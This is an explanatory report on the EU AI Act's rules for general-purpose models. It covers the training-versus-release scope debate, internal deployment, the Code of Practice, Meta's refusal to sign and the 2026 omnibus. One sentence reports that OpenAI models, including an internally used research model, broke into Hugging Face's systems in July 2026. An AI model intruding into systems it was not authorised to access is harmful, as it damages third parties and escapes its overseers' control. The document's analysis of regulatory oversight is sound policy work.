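# Will the EU AI Act's general-purpose model obligations slow frontier AI development?

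## What the law requires, and whether it reaches training (to August 2025)

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules concern AI systems, which are finished applications with a particular use. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks and which companies can build into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. The Council and the Parliament added this chapter to the European Commission's 2021 proposal during negotiations, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the Parliament's research service.

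The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025. Whether they slow the development of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) can mean three things: whether laboratories in places such as California or China train their next models later or less ambitiously because of the law, whether models reach Europeans later, and whether Europe's own developers, such as Mistral in France, progress more slowly. The answers can differ. A company that withholds a model from Europe for three months delays it only for Europeans, and may give a European rival an opening.

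The Act's effect on frontier development depends largely on when the duties begin. If they begin only when a company brings a model to the European market, the company can train it without regard to the law, and any burden falls on the release. If they begin with training, the law could also affect the pace of development worldwide.

### Two tiers of duties

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning a company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must give usable information to companies that build the model into their own products. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content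 it used for training. Article 54 also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before the model goes on the market.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's top tier. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced models and large enough to affect the Union market, through a model's reach or through harm to such things as public health, safety or fundamental rights. The articles are short, and the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out specific measures for meeting them.

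The tiers differ mainly in training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The Act describes the lower tier only in words. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began, added a numerical threshold. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about that much compute. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that the draft had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. A model that only transcribes speech is not considered general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP,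 but a model below the threshold is included if it turns out to be broadly capable.

The Act itself sets the upper threshold. Article 51 presumes that a model has top-tier capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold. The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the top tier. A provider may contest the presumption, but it bears the burden of proof and must meet the top tier's duties while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safety measures as a ground for exemption, because a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to contain.

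The rules for counting computation matter to providers near the compute threshold. Providers must include the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even data they discard. They may leave out evaluations, failed experiments whose results they discard, and the training of a larger "parent" model that they distil into a smaller one. The rules allow the estimate to be off by up to 30 per cent.

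A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold or of learning that it will, whichever comes first. Because companies allocate computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run starts, so the notification can be due before the model exists.

Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights, its architecture and information on its use, does not have to prepare the documentation for the AI Office and for other companies, or appoint a representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. A model does not qualify if the provider charges for access, or if the licence bans commercial use or requires companies with very many users to get a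 separate licence. Models with systemic risk do not qualify either, so releasing a frontier model openly does not exempt its provider from any of these duties.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for models new to the market. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission does not ask them to retrain an old model where they cannot undo past actions, if they disclose and justify the gap. The Commission's power to enforce the duties, including through fines, began on 2 August 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems (applications in listed sensitive uses or regulated products) but did not change the enforcement date for models, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explained in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

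### The argument that the law governs release and not training

The Act's provisions on scope seem to leave out training. Under Article 1(2)(e), in the copy held by the online archive ETO AGORA, the Act sets rules "for the placing on the market of general-purpose AI models". Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place such models on the Union market, wherever those providers are based. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. The same paragraph also covers providers "putting into service" AI systems, which includes supplying a system for their own use, but it has no equivalent provision for models.

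Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model is placed on the market or put into service, except testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(63) goes further. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their market release, so a model still in the laboratory would fall outside the regulated category and need no exemption. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describes the duties as applying "once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market". The 2026 amendments did not change paragraph 1(a) or paragraph 8 of Article 2.

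On this reading, the Act applies only when a company places a model on the EU market, so the company can train what it likes, as fast as it likes. The Act's drafters modelled it on EU product safety law, which has generally worked the same way for toys and machines.

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, and under Recital 114 they should do so continuously, "along the entire model's lifecycle". Recital 115 uses nearly the same phrase for the security of the model and, where appropriate, of its physical infrastructure. The European Commission treats that lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, which gives a model its general abilities, and as including all later development by the same provider, before or after release. Risk assessment must therefore take place during training, with fuller checks at intervals and before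 key decisions.

Timing probably reconciles this with Article 2(8). A company becomes answerable for a model's whole history when it places the model on the market, and if it never does so, it never becomes answerable. The duties during training would then depend on whether the company plans to market the model, and the guidelines do refer to providers who train a model "with a view to placing it on the market".

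This reconciliation fits the notification rule less well. The two-week deadline is in Article 52, an operative article rather than a recital, and it can expire while the model is still in training. But Article 52 concerns general-purpose AI models, and a model in development may not meet the definition in Article 3(63). A court would have to either disregard part of the notification rule's wording or stretch the definition. The guidelines do not settle the matter, because they bind the Commission's enforcement in practice but not the companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. No court has yet ruled on the point.

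Even if the reply is right about the law, it shows only that the Act applies to training, not that the Act slows it. The early notification consists of a FLOP figure with two significant digits and a description of how the provider arrived at it. The guidelines don't require a company to get the Commission's consent before it starts or continues a training run or releases the resulting model. The Act also sets no ceiling on compute. Extra duties start at 10^25 FLOP, and a provider that meets them may train a model with a hundred times that much compute. Any delay from Article 55 has to come from the evaluations and security work it requires, some of which a careful developer would do anyway.

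### Models that stay inside the company

The question of scope matters most for what researchers call internal deployment, where a company uses a model itself without releasing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before the public could try it. Companies have a growing reason to hold back their best models for a while, because those models write code and run experiments for the next generation. If unreleased models speed up research, the worldwide pace of frontier AI depends heavily on internal use, which the market trigger may not cover at all.

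Matteo Pistillo of the safety research organisation Apollo Research argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) that the Act covers most such internal use. Unlike California's law on frontier AI, the Act does not explicitly name internal use, so he relies on several provisions. His main argument relies on another sentence of Recital 97, which says that when a provider integrates its own model into its own AI system and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the Union. A model is of little use inside a company until it is connected to tools, code and permissions, which turns it into a system. On this reading, internal use puts the system into service, and the model inside it counts as placed on the market.

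Pistillo also argues that if the Act covered internal systems but not internal general-purpose models, it would apply to the weaker models but not the most powerful ones.

Pistillo allows one narrow exception, under Article 2(6), for systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". He contrasts this with product-oriented research, which the Act treats differently, and borrows a test from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour, but not a model that improves the training pipeline for the next commercial release. He concedes that the analogy is loose, because some scientific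 research, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is far larger than laboratory scale.

A more serious difficulty is that Recital 97 also exempts some internal use, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties do not apply where a company uses its own model only for internal work, provided that this work is not "essential" to the products or services it supplies to others and does not affect people's rights. The guidelines list internal use as a form of placing on the market if the process is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the Union. Pistillo cites this passage in support but quotes only the words about internal processes, omitting the condition. The dispute is over whether a model that helps to design next year's model is "essential" to a product. Perhaps it is if the company could not have built the product without it, but this is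 much harder to argue if the model merely saved the engineers some weeks. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, calls the integration rule a legal fiction and regrets that the Commission quoted it without explaining its limits.

Pistillo's argument is also weak on geography, because the own use has to take place "in the Union" and he himself finds it unclear what that will mean. His argument would be fairly strong if staff in a Paris or Dublin office used an internal coding agent, but not if the model were used only inside a San Francisco office.

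Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper of MIT also rely on Recital 97 to conclude that the Act covers most general-purpose models in operational use inside companies, though they say key boundaries are untested. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the EU rules with laws in California and New York and a US federal bill. It identifies three gaps in these frameworks, the first of which is unclear scope. Another is that the rules are written as if the product were stable. A company can fine-tune an internal model every day and keep giving it new tools, but the Code of Practice calls for an updated risk report only when capabilities change materially, and the provider judges what is material. Many small changes can therefore add up to a large one without any of them triggering an update.

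The remaining gap they identify is the regulator's lack of information about internal models. A regulator can learn about a released model from users, outside researchers and competitors, none of whom can examine an internal one. Providers owe detailed reports on a model when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper find, the AI Office would mostly see a high-level account of the company's safety procedures, and then any serious incidents. Under the Recital 97 reading, the detailed report should be due for internal models too, which would narrow the gap. But some of it would remain even if Pistillo's argument were fully accepted, because a duty to notify does little if the company believes it has no such duty and the regulator does not know that the model exists.

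In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. In mid-October, lawyers were still disputing whether the Act covers such incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warned companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house falls outside the Act. A legal commentary in Chinese, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), read the same definitions in the Act as a structural loophole that excludes unreleased models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, held that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act but that later incidents may not be covered.

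### One model under three release plans

Suppose a California laboratory starts training a model in a Texas data centre after August 2025, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

EU law applies to a training run in the United States if the laboratory plans to release the model in the EU. The laboratory estimates the compute before the run and notifies the Commission within two weeks of finding that the total will exceed the threshold. During training, it assesses and mitigates systemic risks and secures the model, which can mean securing a data centre in Texas. Before release, it appoints a representative in the EU, completes the documentation and publishes the training summary. It continues to assess risks and report incidents for as long as the model is in use.

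If the laboratory releases the model everywhere except the EU, it has no obligations under Chapter V, provided that it has excluded the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way", as the European Commission puts it, and that the exclusion covers products other companies build on the model. Without such an exclusion, the Californian laboratory would become a provider under the Act if a Korean firm put the model into an app and sold the app in Germany. With the exclusion, the Korean firm would be the provider and would be responsible for the model, even though it did not train it.

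In principle, developers anywhere can avoid the duties by keeping a model off the EU market, since the duties depend on where the model is offered, not where the company is based. A Paris laboratory would lose its home customers by doing this. An American one would lose some revenue, and Europeans would get the model later or not at all, but the worldwide pace of development need not change. If the American laboratory decided to enter the EU market six months later, however, the Article 55 duties would apply from the start of a training run that had been carried out without considering them. The guidelines' explicit relief from retraining covers only models that were on the market before August 2025.

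If the laboratory only uses the model internally, its obligations depend on which reading of the Act prevails. On the plain words of Article 2(1)(a), it has none. On Pistillo's reading, it has the same obligations as for a public release in the EU as soon as engineers in a European office work with a system built on the model, unless the sole purpose is scientific research. Under the Commission's test, the answer would depend on whether the internal work is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the Union.

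The laboratory might also keep the large model at home, distil a smaller one from it and sell that one in Europe. The guidelines support two readings of this case. The large model's training does not count towards the small model's compute, which could keep the small one below 10^25 FLOP. But the Commission also lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins, and it treats everything a provider develops downstream of a large pre-training run as part of a single model's lifecycle. If that includes the distilled model, releasing it in Europe could bring the training run in Texas under Article 55.

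## The Code of Practice and Meta's refusal to sign (July and August 2025)

Article 56 of the Act provides for the Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they meet Articles 53 and 55. The Commission appointed independent experts to write it. The European Parliament's research service noted that they missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 (EPRS, 2025). The Commission published the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

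The Code has three chapters, two of which, Transparency and Copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. Under the Transparency chapter, a provider fills in a standard form on the model's design, training data, computing power and energy use, and keeps it for at least ten years. Under the Copyright chapter, a provider collects only lawfully accessible web content, respects machine-readable opt-outs, takes technical steps against infringing outputs and handles complaints from rights holders, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

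The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and it is the part of the code that could affect the pace of frontier development. Its chairs were the AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, with six vice-chairs. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for these models. The final chapter has ten, though one commitment can contain many measures.

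### The framework and the tests during training

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company will test its models during development, how much risk it will accept, which safeguards it would need at each level of risk, and when it expects its models to reach the next level. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires the company to approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. The company must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Because the company has two weeks to notify the Commission, the Framework can be due six weeks after the company learns that a model will pass the compute threshold, quite possibly while the model is still in training.

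Measure 1.2 provides for two kinds of risk assessment. Throughout the model's life, the company runs light tests, which may be automated, at points it chooses, such as a given amount of training compute. It must also complete a full assessment before release, and another if later events materially undermine the first. A full assessment must cover four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company also looks for other systemic risks. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, but the estimate can be as loose as "moderate".

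An ordinary training run therefore needs only the light tests, which do not have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. A worrying result can require a full assessment earlier.

### The decision to proceed

Under Commitment 4, the company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, it may "only proceed with the development", release or use of the model if they are. Of the Code's provisions, this one comes closest to a power to stop a training run.

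The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one above the model's current level. It must justify the tiers in writing and add a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests that may understate a model's abilities. But the Code puts no number on acceptable risk and does not require the AI Office to approve the criteria. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI contrasts this with American aviation, where the regulator accepts less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours.

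Suppose a laboratory has a tier for models that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and its Framework requires tested filters and stronger security at that tier. Halfway through training, a light test indicates that the model has reached it. Training can continue if the safeguards are ready, but otherwise it must wait until the laboratory has reduced the risk and assessed it again. If the laboratory had set its first tier at help with *novel* weapons, the same result might not have triggered any of these requirements.

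Even in the first case, the text is unclear about whether training must stop. The specific steps listed in Measure 4.2 are to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, to add safeguards and to repeat the assessment. The list doesn't include halting training, and the measure refers to development, release "and/or" use. A company could argue that it can safely keep training a model that is too dangerous to release, as long as its security is good. That argument would be much weaker if the risk was theft or loss of control, which can arise before release.

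The Code defines "use" to include the signatory's own use, so Measure 4.2 also covers a future product while the company is using it internally. Papadatos takes the narrower view of the Act's scope and thinks the Code doesn't cover models that are never released outside the company.

A company could also loosen its criteria, because Measure 1.3 lets a signatory update its Framework. The signatory must record how and why it made the change, keep the Framework at least state of the art and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore went too far when it argued that fixing the criteria in advance prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release (CSET, 2025).

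*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many developers increasingly assess a model's "marginal risk", the risk it adds to some baseline. If the baseline is what competitors already offer, each risky release makes the next one look more acceptable. The Code does not rule this out. Measure 4.2 can hold a cautious company to its own standard, but it does little to constrain a company whose standard is lenient from the start.

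### Release, security and incidents

Before release, the company writes a Model Report with its test results, its reasons for considering the risks acceptable and a broad outline of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the company doesn't have to wait for a reply. It may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office has an interim version and considers the company to be acting in good faith, so the report alone need not delay a release.

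The company updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed or a stronger one is due within a month. If it deliberately changes a model enough to require an updated report, it must finish the update and the underlying assessment before the change reaches the market. This could be a nuisance for companies that improve their models every few weeks.

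Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The Code also considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, whether internal or external, so a laboratory that began looking for evaluators only after training could lose about eight weeks. It would lose much less time if it issued the call during training and had the evaluators prepare their tests on earlier versions of the model.

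The Code's security rules require companies to protect their models against insiders and outside groups. The benchmark for an outside group is roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. Companies can phase in the protections as a model becomes more capable. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

When a model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for the company's first report depends on the harm and is counted from when the company learns of the model's involvement. The company has two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Updates are due at least every four weeks after that, and the final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

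### What the laboratories had already promised

Much of this resembles policies that frontier developers had already adopted. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the model evaluation organisation METR, compares the published policies of twelve companies and lists the Code's corresponding measures alongside them. Nine of the policies include capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. Meta's policy includes all three. In it, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reaches its "critical" risk threshold if the company cannot reduce the risk.

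CSET nevertheless judged in July 2025 that the Safety and Security chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". The two findings are compatible, because METR checked whether a policy contains an element, so a vague promise counted as much as a firm one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how firm the promises were, scoring the same number of company frameworks on 65 criteria. The median score was 18 per cent; Anthropic scored highest at 34 and Cohere lowest at 8. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as a pause in development, and some had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification.

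These scores don't measure how close company frameworks come to meeting the Code, because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Code itself might not score very well on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that company frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, and the Code doesn't require them either.

The Code adds more clearly to the range of risks covered and to outside scrutiny. Papadatos noted that when the Code appeared, Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation and Meta's did not address loss of control. The Code also makes outside evaluation the default and gives a regulator the full reports. For the laboratories with the most developed policies, signing meant more testing and documentation but little new reason to stop training. A signatory may withdraw at any time, just as a company may rewrite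 its own policy, but the duties in Article 55 still apply.

### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. It did not list Meta or the large Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

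Google signed, but warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act and the Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI". It singled out departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets. The Code has no approval step, so the concern about approvals presumably refers to the work before a release, or to how the AI Office would act in practice. Google's warning was about Europe, and the company did not predict that its own research would slow.

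xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI thus accepted the one chapter that deals with the development of frontier models. It has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

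Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code.

### Meta's objections

Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025. Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", though he did not name any particular measure. He also endorsed the concerns of European companies that had asked for a delay. He argued that the over-reach would "throttle" the development and release of frontier models in Europe and hold back European firms that wanted to build products on them.

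The Code's text partly supports the complaint about uncertainty. Safeguards must be "appropriate", and many methods must be "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice, so the standard keeps changing. Signing also doesn't settle whether a company complies with the law. Under the Code, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and the Act reserves the formal "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators would assume compliance, for European harmonised standards. CSET and Papadatos both wrote, incorrectly, that signatories gain this presumption.

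The Commission says that signing brings more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance, and that for signatories it will focus its enforcement on adherence to the Code. The comparison seems right, because Article 55 is worded more vaguely than the Code, and a company that refuses to sign still has to comply with Article 55. Kaplan's complaint is a fair criticism of the Code, but refusing to sign does not give Meta more certainty.

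The claim that the Code goes beyond the Act is easier to defend. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, had made the same complaint about an earlier version. It objected to detailed documentation, copyright measures, outside evaluators with "non-restrictive" access and a fixed share of engineering hours for risk assessment. The final text omits the fixed share but keeps outside evaluation as the default, whereas Recital 114 of the Act mentions external testing only "as appropriate". Article 53 requires a copyright policy but, unlike the Code, does not spell out technical steps against infringing outputs. Article 55 requires companies to mitigate risks, but Measure 4.2 of the Code also bars them from proceeding until the risks are acceptable.

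The people who wrote the chapter described it, in a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, as a voluntary tool that specifies "a way of complying" with some of the Act's duties. On this view, a detailed measure doesn't add legal duties, because a provider can comply in another way. This is legally correct, but the Commission also uses the Code as a benchmark for companies that don't sign.

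Kaplan made his prediction about frontier AI in Europe before the duties had begun. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) noted that Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness had also counted the AI Act among the "onerous" barriers to innovation. But neither the chapter nor the Act caps compute or requires a licence, and a developer that plans ahead can do much of the compliance work during training.

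Meta could find the chapter harder to comply with than its rivals would, because it had released its Llama models with downloadable weights. Safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, in which a user retrains the model to remove them, and a company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. A dangerous model might therefore meet the chapter's requirements when offered through a monitored interface but not when released openly. Yet Meta's own policy already ruled out releasing models at its "high" risk threshold. The European companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed, which is some evidence against the claim that the Code would stunt European companies, though signing is much less of a burden for a company with no model in the top tier.

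### What refusal changes

Meta must still meet every obligation that Articles 53 and 55 impose on its models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that does not sign the Code must show compliance by other adequate means and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects the provider to explain why those measures suffice, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's. The provider may also receive more requests for information and model access throughout its models' life, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider works. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

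Refusing to sign therefore gives Meta more freedom in how it complies, and perhaps a better position to argue in court that a given measure exceeds the Act. Meta must still assess risks and maintain security, and it may well face more paperwork than if it had signed. If the Act delays Meta's models in Europe, staying out of the Code is unlikely to remove the delay.

Meta was still missing from the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. But it does not reject all EU codes, since it signed a separate one on marking AI-generated content in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days*.

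## The campaign for a pause and the digital omnibus (July 2025 to July 2026)

On 3 July 2025, dozens of European companies asked the Commission to postpone key parts of the AI Act for two years. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published their letter under the title "Stop the Clock". The Code of Practice came out a week later, and Meta refused to sign it the week after that.

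heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* counted 46 signatories at the time, and the initiative now lists 58. They include the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Siemens Energy and TotalEnergies, along with several trade associations. Most of these organisations use AI models and do not train them. The main exceptions are Mistral, Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. Until then, heise online noted, most of the lobbying against the Act had come from large American technology companies.

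The signatories complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations", which they said endangered Europe's AI developers and kept other industries from deploying AI as widely as global competition required. They argued that companies could not prepare properly while the guidelines and standards were unfinished. They wanted the pause to cover both the rules for high-risk systems, due in August 2026, and the duties on general-purpose models, due in August 2025, for which the Code had not yet appeared. They also wanted the EU to use the two years to simplify the rules.

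The letter is about European companies and the use of AI in Europe. The signatories did not argue that the Act would slow frontier development elsewhere or name a model it would delay. Mistral signed the Code about four weeks later.

### The Commission's refusal

Poland had already raised a possible pause at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had considered some form of delay. The United States had also put pressure on the EU, with Vice President JD Vance attacking "excessive" EU regulation in February, according to The Sun's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*.

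In June the Commission said it was open to a pause if the tools companies needed to comply were not ready in time (MLex, *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*, 2025), but in July it kept to the timetable. The Code's publication removed the letter's most specific argument for pausing the model duties, which began as planned.

The Commission's June condition explains much of what happened next, because the main compliance tool for general-purpose models was ready, though late, while the tools for high-risk systems were not.

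### What changed by November

Companies that build high-risk systems were waiting for harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from Europe's standards bodies. Systems that meet these standards are presumed to comply with the legal requirements they cover. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

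The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on 19 November, proposed delaying the high-risk rules, citing missing standards and guidance. The Commission also noted that member states were late in designating the authorities to enforce these rules and the bodies to certify products, and warned that these problems could raise compliance costs and slow innovation.

Competitiveness was the broader political reason. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, EU leaders had been asking for simpler rules since October 2024, partly in response to Mario Draghi's report, and the Commission produced ten packages of amendments to EU law from February 2025. One package included the AI proposal.

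The two practical reasons apply only weakly to general-purpose models. The Commission supervises models, so late national authorities don't delay supervision. There are no harmonised standards for models either, and the Commission had not requested any by October 2026, but providers could use the Code instead. Only the competitiveness argument applied equally to both sets of rules, and the Commission did not use it to propose a delay for models. It noted in its proposal that the model duties already applied.

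### From proposal to law

The Commission wanted the start date of the high-risk rules to depend on when it decided that adequate standards or guidance existed. Companies would then have six months to comply for listed sensitive uses and a year for regulated products. CADE Project's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* described this as a moving target for businesses. The proposal also set a final date on which the rules would apply even if the Commission had not made that decision.

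The Commission carried out no impact assessment, saying that the amendments were technical and left no real policy options to compare. It initially estimated the savings at about €297 million to €433 million.

The European Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April, but they disagreed over the list of regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 29 June.

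Sources differ on when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) was adopted. Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026, which is before either institution's final vote. The EU's official legal database dates the regulation to 8 July, the day it was signed. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk deadline.

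Parliament and the Council replaced the Commission's sliding start with fixed dates:

| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
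| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Compliance of models that were on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | No change |

The companies had asked for a two-year delay to all the obligations. The omnibus delayed the rules for listed high-risk uses by 16 months and the rules for regulated products by 12 months, but it did not delay the obligations for general-purpose models.

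### Why the model duties kept their dates

Article 113 of the Act sets its timetable. Under point (b), reproduced in the law firm William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), Chapter V on general-purpose models applies from 2 August 2025. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaces points (a) and (c) and adds a point (d), but leaves point (b) unchanged.

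The new point (c) delays only "Chapter III, Sections 1, 2, and 3", the rules on high-risk systems. Recital 40 gives late standards and late national authorities as the reasons for the delay, and it too refers only to those sections.

Article 113 also sets the start date for fines on model providers. Point (b) makes an exception for the article on these fines, so they start on the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026. The omnibus kept that date, although legislators were already rewriting Article 113 and could have postponed the fines by adding one line.

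They also left the model duties in Articles 53 and 55 unchanged, along with the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In Chapter V, they amended only Article 56(6), which concerns codes of practice.

### What did change for model providers

The amendment to Article 56(6) removes the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" throughout the Union by a formal legal act, which it had never used for the Code. The Commission can now only assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that codes have limited legal effect anyway. The change removes one way the Commission might have extended the Code to companies that had not signed it, such as Meta. This is the closest the omnibus comes to loosening the model rules, but it does not release anyone from a duty.

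Other changes affect the products that these companies build on their models. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. OpenAI's ChatGPT is one example. The Office also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, including law enforcement, border management and financial institutions.

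For these systems, the AI Office can demand information, inspect business premises in the Union and make a company's promises binding. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose periodic penalties, capped at 5 per cent of average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day. It can also restrict a system or withdraw it from the market. These powers could delay or interrupt a product in Europe, but they don't give the office control over training. Having a single supervisor may save a company time, since it no longer has to deal with several national authorities over the same chatbot.

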